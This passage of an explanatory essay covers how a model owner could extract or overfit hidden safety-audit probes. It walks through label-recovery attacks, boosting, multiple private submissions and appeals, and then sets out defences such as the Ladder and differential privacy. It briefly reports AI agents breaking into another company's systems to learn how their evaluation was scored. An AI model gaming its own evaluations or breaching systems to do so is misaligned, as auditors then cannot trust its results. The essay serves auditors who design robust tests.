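An exact count provides more information than a verdict. With 100 deciding probes, the count can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, so it provides at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Dividing 464.4 bits by that gives the minimum of 70 audits.

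Mathematicians know this version as the coin-weighing problem. Some coins in a pile are counterfeit and lighter than the rest by a known amount. A spring scale shows the exact weight of any handful, so the tester can work out how many counterfeits it contains. As *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012) recounts, Erdős and Rényi showed in 1963 that the number of weighings needed to identify the counterfeits among n coins grows only in proportion to n/log n. Lindström, and Cantor and Mills, later found the best possible constant of proportionality. For 1,000 coins, any number of which may be counterfeit, their formula gives about 200 weighings, and the tester can plan all of them in advance.

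Knowing that exactly 100 count helps further, but the owner probably can't reach the minimum of 70 audits. If the owner fails a random half of the prompts, the count will nearly always be between 40 and 60, so it gives only about 4.3 bits of information. Aldridge and colleagues explain that this bunching doubles the number of tests needed when they are all planned in advance, at least in large problems where few items count. They also describe an efficient adaptive method by Bshouty. The formula for that method gives between 100 and 200 audits for our example, but this is a rough guide because the formula is also meant for such problems.

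So the owner needs several hundred fewer audits to work out which probes count if the auditor reports the number of unacceptable answers rather than only pass or fail. A patient owner can also avoid attention by testing prompts one at a time, without ever failing an audit.

### A leaderboard with 12,000 labels

Machine-learning competitions meet all five conditions more often than safety audits do. The organiser publishes the test questions but keeps the correct answers, called labels, secret. Contestants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. On Kaggle, a company that hosts many of these contests, the leaderboard score usually depends on only some of the labels, and contestants don't know which.

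*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) simulated a contest of this kind with 12,000 yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001, as Kaggle did. Changing one answer that counts moves a contestant's error rate by 1/4,000, or 0.00025, which is 25 times the rounding step and therefore easy to see. If the error rate doesn't move, the label doesn't count. If it rises, the old answer was right, and if it falls, the new one is. When a label counts, the contestant therefore also learns the correct answer, whereas the owner in a refusal test knows from the start which answers are acceptable.

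Changing several answers at once is less useful here than in the audit, because a correction and a new mistake cancel out in the score. Testing the labels one at a time takes about 12,000 submissions, or more than six years at five a day. The contestant has to find out which 4,000 labels count and what each of them is, and by the counting argument no method can guarantee that in fewer than about 1,255 submissions. Blum and Hardt's attack avoids this problem by raising the score without identifying any label.

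Contestants might recover the labels to get more training data for a final entry, or to discourage rivals with an inflated leaderboard score, according to *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016).

### Every label in one number

Some scores reveal much more than a count does. Log-loss, a common score for models that give probabilities, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Because the contestant chooses the probabilities, it can make each item affect the score by a different amount.

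*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use prime numbers to recover the correct answers from a log-loss score. In its example there are five yes-or-no items, and the contestant gives "yes" a probability of 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. Each fraction is p/(1 + p) for one of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. If the correct answers are no, yes, yes, no, yes, the log-loss is about 0.747. The contestant multiplies this by −5, takes the exponential, and multiplies by the product of the denominators, 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12, to get 165. The only way to write 165 as a product of primes is 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth answers are "yes".

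With unlimited precision, this recovers any number of labels from a single score, but on an ordinary computer the numbers soon become too long. One score was enough to recover every label in sets of up to 10, but not in large sets. With one submission for every five labels, the attack recovered all 25,000 labels of a film-review dataset, using about 53 milliseconds of calculation. A contestant limited to five submissions a day would need almost three years to make all 5,000.

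Random errors in the score do not reliably protect the labels. Aggarwal and colleagues also have a version of their method that works when the contestant knows how large the error can be, though it recovers fewer labels at a time. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) extends the approach to many other scoring formulas.

Jacob Whitehill had already tried something similar in a real Kaggle contest, which he describes in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017). Entrants had to sort cervical scans into three categories. The first stage had 512 test images, all of which counted toward the score, and allowed five submissions a day. For most images, Whitehill gave each category a probability of one third, which adds the same known amount to the loss whatever the correct label is. For a small batch, he chose probabilities so that every possible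 combination of labels would produce a visibly different score. A batch of six images has 3⁶ = 729 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. In fewer than 100 submissions, he recovered every label and reached a perfect score and fourth place out of 848, without training a model or downloading the images.

This attack recovers the labels when all of them count. In the same paper, Whitehill adapts it to a score based on an unknown but fixed subset. The contestant gives one item unequal probabilities and leaves all the others at one third. If the score differs from the natural logarithm of 3, that item counts, and the contestant can estimate from the size of the difference how many items count in total. The contestant then works in batches of four, with four possible states for each item, since it either doesn't count or counts with one of three labels.

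He tested this in a simulation in which 512 of 2,048 items counted. When the scores had five decimal places, 93.6% of the recovered labels were right, and when they had one, 38.8% were. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for how well the attack identified the items that counted.

The AUC, another common score, reveals less. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four items, which the contestant rates at 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the first and third items must be positive and the other two negative. In a larger example, the contestant knows that there are 45 negative and 55 positive items. From an AUC of 0.985, the contestant can then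 deduce that the 7 lowest-ranked items are negative and the 17 highest-ranked are positive. But for most of the items in between, many labellings fit the same score, and Whitehill proves that the number of labellings that fit a given score grows exponentially with the size of the test.

If an audit grades answers, the owner might be able to work out which of several prompts count from a single result, by losing a different number of points on each. It can't do this when the audit only counts unacceptable answers, because every answer adds either 0 or 1. Suppose the auditor marks each answer out of ten and reports the exact total. The owner answers perfectly except on four prompts, where it deliberately loses 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. If the total is 10 points short, the second and fourth prompts count and the other two don't, because no other combination adds up to 10. At four prompts per audit,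 the owner would need 250 audits to test all 1,000. It would also have to predict the marks very precisely, which is much harder than writing a plainly unacceptable answer.

### What the owner learns from elsewhere

These minimums apply only if the owner starts with no idea which prompts count and learns only from the results. Any other clue lowers them. For example, a clue that narrows the candidates from 1,000 prompts to 200 lowers the minimum number of verdicts from 465 to 196.

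The owner's server logs may well contain clues about which prompts count. An auditor might send each deciding prompt five times, to average out the randomness in the model's answers, and each of the others only once. It might also ask follow-up questions only where it intends to score the answer. To avoid leaving these clues, the auditor can treat all 1,000 prompts alike and choose the 100 deciding prompts after the last answer has come in, so the traffic can't depend on the choice.

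Reusing only the deciding probes can reveal them, even if the owner never sees any results. Suppose the auditor keeps its 100 deciding probes from one year to the next but hides them among 900 new prompts. The owner can compare the two years' logs, and the 100 prompts that appear in both are the ones that count. Two companies could do the same by swapping logs if the auditor hid the same deciding probes among different prompts for each company. The auditor therefore has to reuse the other prompts as well, or replace the deciding ones.

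Whitehill succeeded a second time because the organisers reused test images. The second stage of the cervical-scan contest had a larger test set, but its leaderboard used a fixed subset that turned out to be the 512 images from the first stage. He already had all their labels, so he kept his perfect score for about two weeks. The organisers based the final ranking on the whole test set, and he fell to 225th place. In his 2015 paper, Whitehill also warns that contestants can pool what they have learned, or register several accounts to get round a daily limit.

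Someone may also try to access the scoring itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, investigated and concluded that the agents were apparently trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Auditors also reveal information for good reasons. If an auditor publishes 20 of its deciding probes to show the public what the test is like, the minimum number of verdicts needed to find the other 80 falls to about 396. The owner also no longer has to search for the edge, because failing five of the published probes puts the model there immediately.

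An owner could learn far more from appeals. An owner that fails an audit can reasonably ask why, and the auditor might respond by naming six unacceptable answers, the fewest that justify the verdict. The owner fixes those six, leaves every other answer unacceptable, fails again and appeals again. After sixteen appeals, it knows 96 of the deciding probes. It can then pass with 904 unacceptable answers, because at most four of them count.

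## Overfitting to a hidden test through its scores

An owner can use its scores to do better on the deciding probes without ever finding out which ones they are. Blum and Hardt describe how this works in a leaderboard contest with yes-or-no questions. The contestant goes through four steps:

1. Fill in k lists by tossing a coin for every answer.
2. Submit all the lists and note their scores.
3. Throw away every list that scored below 50%.
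4. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

The boosting attack is named after a family of methods that combine many weak predictors into a strong one. Suppose a contest has nine questions but only the first five count, and a contestant submits five random lists of answers.

| | Questions 1–5 (counted) | Questions 6–9 (not counted) | Score | Kept? |
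|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Y N Y Y N | N Y Y N | | |
| List A | Y N N Y Y | N N Y Y | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| List B | N N Y N N | Y Y N N | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| List C | Y Y Y N N | N Y N Y | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| List D | N Y Y N N | Y Y Y Y | 2 of 5 | No |
| List E | Y Y N N Y | N Y Y Y | 1 of 5 | No |
| Majority of A, B and C | Y N Y N N | N Y N Y | 4 of 5 | |

Lists A, B and C each make two mistakes on the counted questions, but mostly on different ones. Two of them are wrong together only on question 4, so the majority gets the other four right. This is about typical, since the majority of three kept lists is right 77% of the time on average when five questions count. On the last four questions the majority gets two right, no better than flipping a coin. List E was the best of the five there, but the contestant discarded it because those questions don't affect the score.

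### Why the gain grows with the square root of k/n

If n questions count toward the score, a random list's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is about 0.8 percentage points when n is 4,000. The lists that beat 50% do so by about 0.4/√n on average, or 0.6 points. Each answer in a kept list is therefore slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss.

The vote magnifies this small advantage. With m lists voting, the correct answer's expected lead grows in proportion to m, while the random scatter in the vote grows only in proportion to √m. The chance that the majority is right therefore rises above 50% in proportion to √m. About half the lists survive, so m is about k/2. An advantage proportional to 1/√n, magnified by √k, gives a gain proportional to √(k/n). As long as k is well below n, the expected score works out at roughly

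1/2 + 0.23 √(k/n)

The contestant needs four times as many submissions to double the gain. An auditor who counts four times as many answers cuts the gain in half. The gain doesn't extend to the uncounted questions, because no score depended on them and the contestant's choice of lists therefore couldn't favour the right answers there.

In Blum and Hardt's simulated contest with 4,000 counted labels, the final list's leaderboard score was strongly inflated, but the list was right on about half of the 8,000 uncounted labels. By the formula, the score on the counted labels should reach about 57% after 400 submissions and 61% after 1,000. With 1,000 submissions, testing labels one at a time would reach about 54%, and submitting random lists and keeping the best would reach about 52.6%. The attack also works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 points here, so rounding scores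 to five decimal places doesn't stop it.

A model owner can overfit to a hidden test without reading its questions. If the model runs in a sealed environment, the owner could have each submission answer by a different arbitrary rule, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters. The final model would take a majority vote among the rules that scored above 50%.

In a refusal test, the owner could use boosting: toss a coin to decide whether each version of the model answers each prompt acceptably, keep the versions with fewer counted failures than average, and combine their answers by majority vote. With 1,000 prompts of which 100 count, this would take roughly 800 audits to reduce the counted failures to five. The splitting search is better here because it takes about 360 audits and identifies every prompt that counts. Boosting is more useful on tests with thousands of counted items,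 where a full search would take too long and a gain of a few points is worth having.

### The best of many honest tries

Many developers build several versions of a model, test them all and report the best score. Because a score depends on luck as well as quality, the top-scoring version has probably had more than its share of luck. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), the problem persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise, not from anyone having seen the questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect for 11 open-weight models and found that the winner's own score consistently overstated its performance.

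Suppose an audit has 1,000 probes and a pass mark of 95%, and a model's true rate of acceptable answers is 94%. The model has about a one in ten chance of passing. If the owner can submit 27 equally good versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 94%.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions if the owner fixes them all before seeing any scores. The best of 1,000 equally good versions has a score inflated by only about 60% more than the best of 27. Boosting inflates the score much more because the contestant uses the scores to build a new submission.

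### Twenty-seven private models from Meta

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used Chatbot Arena before releasing their models. They collected about 5,800 of the site's contests between January and March 2025 and traced the unreleased models to their makers. Meta was testing 27 before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate vision leaderboard. Google was testing 10, and academic laboratories were testing none. A company could publish the score of its favourite version and withhold the others.

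To measure how much multiple submissions could help, the researchers submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can benefit from noise by submitting twice and publishing the higher score.

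LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures conflict. In one place, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objected that the result depends on how widely the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough for a model to beat an equally good one 51.6% of the time. Both sides have an interest in the result, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on it.

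LMArena also pointed out that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so a model that scored high by luck before its release drifts back to its true score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions privately, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes are in. An auditor who reuses a fixed set of probes has no such correction, because if the chosen version scored high on them by luck, it will do so again when the auditor reruns them.

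Private testing also gave companies prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many versions a company could have tried before luck became a plausible explanation for its published lead. They assume that none of the versions is really better than the rival model, and calculate how often the highest-scoring of k versions would still show a lead at least as large as the published one. If that would happen at most 5% of the time, they treat luck across k tries as an unlikely explanation.

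The chance that at least one version passes by luck depends on how alike the versions are. Identical versions add no extra chances, and versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen use 27 versions as their reference, the number Meta had on the Arena. These need the same margin as 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on how similar they are. If the 27 versions in the audit with the 95% pass mark were equivalent to only five independent tries, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one passed.

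Similarity is also easy to misjudge. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). Across all questions, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But the overall score weighted the two benchmarks equally, and the chance variation in that score had a correlation of only 0.46. GSM8K produced 91% of the variation because it is much smaller, and the versions agreed on it less. An auditor who gives a small sub-test the same weight as a large one lets chance affect the score in a similar way. The correlation also depends on what the auditor treats as random. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions.

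Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance, even assuming its developer had tested no other versions. Of the other three leads, one would lose its statistical support if the developer had tested three hidden versions. Only one would keep it with 27 hidden versions, under a strict correction that assumes nothing about how similar the versions are. Yang and Chen don't claim that any of these developers tested versions in secret. Their guarantee doesn't cover versions built in response to benchmark scores, so it offers no protection against boosting.

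### What happened on real leaderboards

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Contestants had repeatedly checked their progress against the public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The result was surprising because, in theory, popular tests should have become unreliable through repeated use long ago.

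The same year, Recht and colleagues tested well-known image classifiers on new pictures gathered to match ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had used for most of a decade. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that the models ranked in nearly the same order on the new data as on the old. Blum and Hardt had earlier seen a similar result in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. After 1,785 submissions by 200 teams, the leading entries did slightly worse on the 3,600 public labels than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

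One exception was a contest to detect Higgs bosons in particle-physics data, which had close to 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Its public score peaked sharply at certain settings, but its private score did not. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, concludes that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so they show that overfitting occurs but not how often.

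A more important limitation for audits is that the image studies are reassuring mainly about rankings, while a pass mark depends on the score itself. Moritz Hardt, who helped devise the boosting attack and worked on the Kaggle study, writes in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the order of models carries over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but their accuracies don't, even when the datasets are similar. An auditor could therefore be right that model A is better than model B but wrong that A is above 95%.

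Hardt also doubts that rankings of language models will be as dependable as those of image classifiers. Developers now train on huge collections of internet text, so outsiders don't know how well that training has prepared a model for a given test. Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable, and adding a weak model to one can change the order at the top. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), his view as of October was that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

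One proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it, so that none has an advantage from better preparation. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to certify one model as customers will use it, because the extra training changes the model.

### Ten thousand scores on a hundred tasks

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Its organisers ran four competitions on the same 100 private tasks, unchanged since 2019. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimated that participants had received about 10,000 scores on those tasks. They called this "a significant risk of overfitting" because each score could reveal a tiny amount about the hidden tasks. The organisers'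 blog post (ARC Prize, 2024) described it more mildly as "some risk".

On a yes-or-no test with 100 counted items, 10,000 scores would be enough to get a nearly perfect result by boosting alone. ARC-AGI is much harder to attack this way. An answer can be a grid of up to 900 squares in ten colours, so a random answer is almost never right, and an attacker has no lists that score above chance to combine. The scores also went to many teams, while boosting requires one contestant to collect them. Chollet and colleagues don't estimate how much overfitting occurred, and comparing the private tasks with their other sets wouldn't reveal it, because they suspected that the sets differed in difficulty.

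Picking the best of many versions is probably a bigger problem with so few tasks. If a program solves half of all such puzzles, its score on 100 of them has a standard deviation of five points, which is more than the three points between second and fifth place in the 2024 contest.

The organisers proposed using one set of tasks for scores during the contest and another for the final result, and making both larger. By the time of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they had 120 fully private tasks for final scoring. ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It tracks how much better models do on its public tasks than on the semi-private ones it uses to test commercial models. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked or developers may have overfitted to them, but the gap would also narrow if models came close to solving both sets.

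### Why an owner with a motive is different

Ordinary developers have several habits that help protect a test from overfitting. Many use the score only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last. Blum and Hardt point out that their proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, does this automatically. Developers also tend to build similar models. The best entries in the photo-quality contest got roughly the same labels wrong, so choosing the top scorer among them depended less on luck than choosing among random lists of labels.

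Kaggle contestants also have a good reason not to overfit. The final ranking uses labels on which they have had no feedback, so a team that selects models for lucky scores on the public leaderboard may lose the prize. The insurance company doesn't have this reason if the audit it practises on is also the one that decides the result. It can also make its versions as different as it likes. The 2019 studies are therefore weak evidence about how a dishonest owner would behave.

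Even an owner with a motive to overfit needs many attempts. Five submissions to a test with 1,000 scored yes-or-no questions would raise the score of a model that guesses at random by less than two points. Improving a good model's score this way is harder. If the model is already right 90% of the time, random changes to its answers spoil nine correct ones for every mistake they fix. An owner who gets one audit a year would do better to look for a leaked copy of the probes, but one who can submit to an automatic test every day and see the exact score each time can make real progress from the scores alone.

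## Limiting what the feedback reveals

An auditor who can't use new probes for every audit can still limit how much the owner learns from the results. Suppose that before the auditor draws any probes, the owner writes down a plan of which model to submit first and which to submit next after each possible series of replies. A plan for 20 audits contains about a million models if the auditor reports only pass or fail, but about 10³⁸ if the auditor reports the number of unacceptable answers out of 100.

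The owner wrote the plan before the probes were drawn, so none of the models in it depends on them. Hoeffding's bound therefore limits each model's chance of getting a misleading result, and the chance that at least one model gets such a result is at most that limit times the number of models in the plan. If the auditor can give fewer different replies, the plan contains fewer models and the owner has less room to overfit. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves more generally that if the feedback can take N different values, acting on it makes a misleading result at most N times as likely as it could be for a choice fixed in advance.

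This works even if a real owner writes nothing down, as long as its decisions follow from the feedback it has received. If it makes some decisions by tossing coins, we can imagine that it tossed all the coins in advance.

### Stopping at the first pass

The auditor can shrink the owner's plan for 20 attempts from a million models to 20 by ending the process at the first pass and drawing new probes for any later audit. An owner about to submit its seventh model has then received only six fails. That is the only possible history at that point, so the plan contains only one seventh model. A plan for k attempts therefore contains k models.

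Let β be the highest chance that any one model that ought to fail will pass by luck. Then

Pr(false pass within k attempts) ≤ kβ

For an audit with 100 hidden probes that allows at most 5 unacceptable answers, this gives the following limits.

| True share of unacceptable answers | Chance of passing one audit | Upper limit over 20 attempts | Upper limit over 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
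| 15% | 0.16% | 3.1% | 78% |
| 20% | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.9% |

The rule protects the auditor well against a very bad model, but not against one that is only somewhat worse than acceptable. An owner with 20 versions that each answer 10% of prompts unacceptably would get at least one through about 70% of the time, if the versions' results were independent. The auditor needs more probes to catch such a model, no matter how little the owner learns from the results.

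In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019), Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues built the rule into a tool that tests each new version of a model before it goes into use. In one of their examples, the tool checks whether accuracy is above 80%, with a tolerance of five percentage points and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of error over 32 versions. The number of labelled examples it needs depends on what the developer is told about the results.

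| What the developer hears | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,536 |
| Pass or fail, with a new test set after the first pass | 2,536 per test set |
| Pass or fail, with the same test set throughout | 6,279 |
| Pass or fail, with a new test set for every version | About 81,000 in total |

So telling the developer about failures requires no extra examples, but a developer who passes with the third version has used up a test set in three attempts. Renggli and colleagues note that the rule is most useful when the test is hard to pass.

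An auditor can also allow a few passes before retiring the probes. With 32 audits and at most two passes, there are 529 possible sequences of results, compared with about 4.3 billion if passes were unlimited. Dwork and colleagues use the same kind of count in a method called SparseValidate, which limits how many times one of the two answers can be given.

All these limits depend on the owner learning about the probes only from the verdicts. If the owner can also read the prompts, it can special-case them, and the limits then provide no evidence of how the model handles other prompts.

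Every failure notice must also be identical, because any comment the auditor adds increases the number of possible feedback histories. If the auditor uses the same probes on several owners who might talk to each other, it must count their attempts together and retire the probes as soon as one owner passes.

The rule also cuts short the search for the deciding probes, because the owner hears nothing more about them after its first pass.

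### The Ladder

A run of bare failures is little help to someone who is improving a model over several months. Competition organisers want to publish scores, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for them. The organiser handles each submission as follows:

1. Work out its score on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the contestant's published best by more than a fixed step η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
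3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With a step of one percentage point, a contestant whose first list of answers scores 80.3% sees a score of 80%. A second list that scores 80.9% leaves the published score at 80%, so the contestant can't tell whether it was slightly better than the first or much worse. A third list that scores 81.2% raises the published score to 81%. Changing a single answer hardly ever moves the published score, so testing the labels one at a time no longer works.

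The proof that this limits overfitting counts the bits needed to write down everything a contestant has heard. The published score can improve only about 1/η times, so it is enough to note when it improved and what the new score was. For t submissions, this takes at most

(1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η)

bits. With a step of one point and 1,000 submissions, that is about 1,900 bits. The exact scores of 1,000 submissions on 4,000 labels could carry about 12,000. A record of B bits can take at most 2^B different forms, so there are at most 2^B possible histories, and the argument about the owner's plan applies again.

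The guarantee is only useful if the exponent in Hoeffding's bound, 2nε², outweighs those bits. A smaller step makes the published scores more precise, but it also allows more improvements and therefore more histories. With the best step size, k submissions and n labels, the published score is, with high probability, within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best score. This error grows far more slowly with k than the √(k/n) error that the boosting attack produces on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k/n), even if contestants choose all their submissions in advance.

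They tested the Ladder against the boosting attack with 4,000 counted labels, using a version that sets its own step size. They made the attack stronger by combining only the lists that set a new record, since the contestant learns nothing about the rest. Even so, the attack inflated the final score by no more than the luck expected in the best of that many random lists. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so only about log k of the k lists give the contestant usable information.

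### Ways round the Ladder

The Ladder protects each account separately. An account's first submission always gets a score, so a contestant who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng (2015) calculates in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that if each contestant has M accounts, the same guarantee takes about M times as many labels. Blum and Hardt assume one account per team, but they also suggest a stricter version that doesn't need this assumption, with one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard. An auditor who deals with a few known companies can limit accounts more easily than a public website can, as long as the auditor watches for subsidiaries.

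The guarantee also requires many labels. Because the error bound contains a cube root, ten times the precision takes about a thousand times as many labels. For an error of 0.01, Zheng puts the number at a million, leaving out the constant and the logarithm. His full formula gives about 22 million for 1,000 submissions from one account. Measuring one fixed model that precisely with 95% confidence takes only about 18,000. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and Zheng knew of no attack that causes as much error as the bound allows, so the Ladder may work better than he could prove.

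He did find an attack on the version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. That version requires a smaller improvement when the new list of answers is very similar to the old one. The contestant starts with half the answers "yes" and half "no", then swaps one "yes" with one "no" in each submission. If both changes are right, the contestant gains two correct answers, while the test requires a gain of only about 1.4. The Ladder therefore publishes the improvement, and the contestant can repeat the process. The version with a fixed step doesn't have this weakness.

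Hiding the scores and publishing only exact ranks doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Zheng's attacks, a contestant with two accounts changes one answer at a time and always submits from the account that is behind. If the change is right, that account overtakes the other. By repeating this, the contestant can reach a perfect score without seeing any scores.

When a leaderboard uses little data, even one account can be enough to attack it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attacked the Ladder in a simulated contest to predict a number from 1,000 measurements, none of which was actually related to that number. The leaderboard used about a third of the 120 cases. The attacker submitted a separate model for each measurement and noted which one last improved the published score. They then kept that measurement, tried adding each of the others, and repeated the process.

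After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard error had fallen to about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. On fresh data, the expected error was still close to 1. The researchers suggest publishing an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data, which makes it harder to see which measurement caused an improvement. This method worked better than the original Ladder in their experiments.

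### Adding noise to the answers

Computer scientists developed differential privacy as a way to publish facts about a group of people while revealing very little about any one of them. A method M that answers questions about a dataset is ε-differentially private if

Pr(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(S′) ∈ O)

for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single record, and any set O of possible answers. In other words, replacing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. A method can achieve this by adding random noise to its answers. In an audit, the records are the probes.

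This limits overfitting because replacing one hidden probe with another the auditor might have drawn would barely change which model the owner ends up with. With ε = 0.02, the probability of any particular model would change by at most about 2%. The final model is therefore almost as likely to answer a fresh probe well as a hidden one. The same holds for every probe in the test, so on average the score on the hidden probes can exceed the score on fresh ones by at most about two percentage points. This limit holds however the owner analyses the noisy answers, because no analysis can extract more information about the probes than the answers contain.

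Dwork and colleagues prove that large gaps are unlikely as well. If all the owner knows about the hidden probes comes from an ε-differentially private method, and its final model scores p̂ on those n probes and p on the whole distribution, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 6e^(−ε²n)

This is only somewhat weaker than Hoeffding's bound for a model fixed in advance.

To report one count of unacceptable answers with ε = 0.02, the auditor has to add noise that typically shifts the count by 50. That is half a percentage point with 10,000 probes, but 50 percentage points with 100 probes, which is too much for the result to be useful. If the auditor reports 100 counts and divides the 0.02 equally among them, the typical error in each count grows to 5,000, and it takes a million probes to bring that down to half a percentage point. A more careful calculation lets the noise grow roughly with the square root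 of the number of counts, which helps when there are many.

Thresholdout, the method Dwork and colleagues propose, saves noise by answering only when it has something new to report. They designed it for data analysts who can use a training set freely but can consult a holdout set only through the algorithm. An auditor could publish a set of practice probes and keep another set hidden, then treat each model as follows:

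1. Compare its scores on the practice probes and the hidden probes.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as four percentage points with some random noise added, repeat the practice score.
3. If the difference is larger, report the score on the hidden probes with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

An owner that hasn't overfitted the practice probes learns only that its practice score is about right. The number of hidden probes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models tested, as long as few of those models draw on the budget. An owner determined to overfit can use up the budget quickly, after which it gets no more answers.

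The researchers tried this in 2015 on made-up data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. They picked 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, which they had used to choose the attributes. When they consulted the holdout only through Thresholdout, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to it. In a second experiment, they gave 20 attributes a weak but real correlation with the label, and the same procedure still found a good classifier.

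The experiment shows that the idea can work, but the proof doesn't cover the experiment, which used a threshold of 0.04 and less noise than the theorem requires. The researchers say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. Taken literally, the theorem would require about 70 million hidden records to keep 1,000 answers within five percentage points with 95% confidence, if ten of those answers could reveal overfitting.

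### How many questions one test can answer

Even with a better method, an auditor can accurately answer only a limited number of questions from the same probes. Hardt and Ullman (2014) showed this in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, and Steinke and Ullman (2014) showed roughly what the limit is in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. With n probes, no method that runs in a reasonable time can accurately answer many more than n² questions if the owner knows what distribution the probes come from and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Both proofs rely on standard assumptions from cryptography.

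Dwork and colleagues describe a method that could answer nearly exponentially many questions, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in each record. They also show that adding independent noise to every answer already allows close to n² questions, so a practical method can't do much better.

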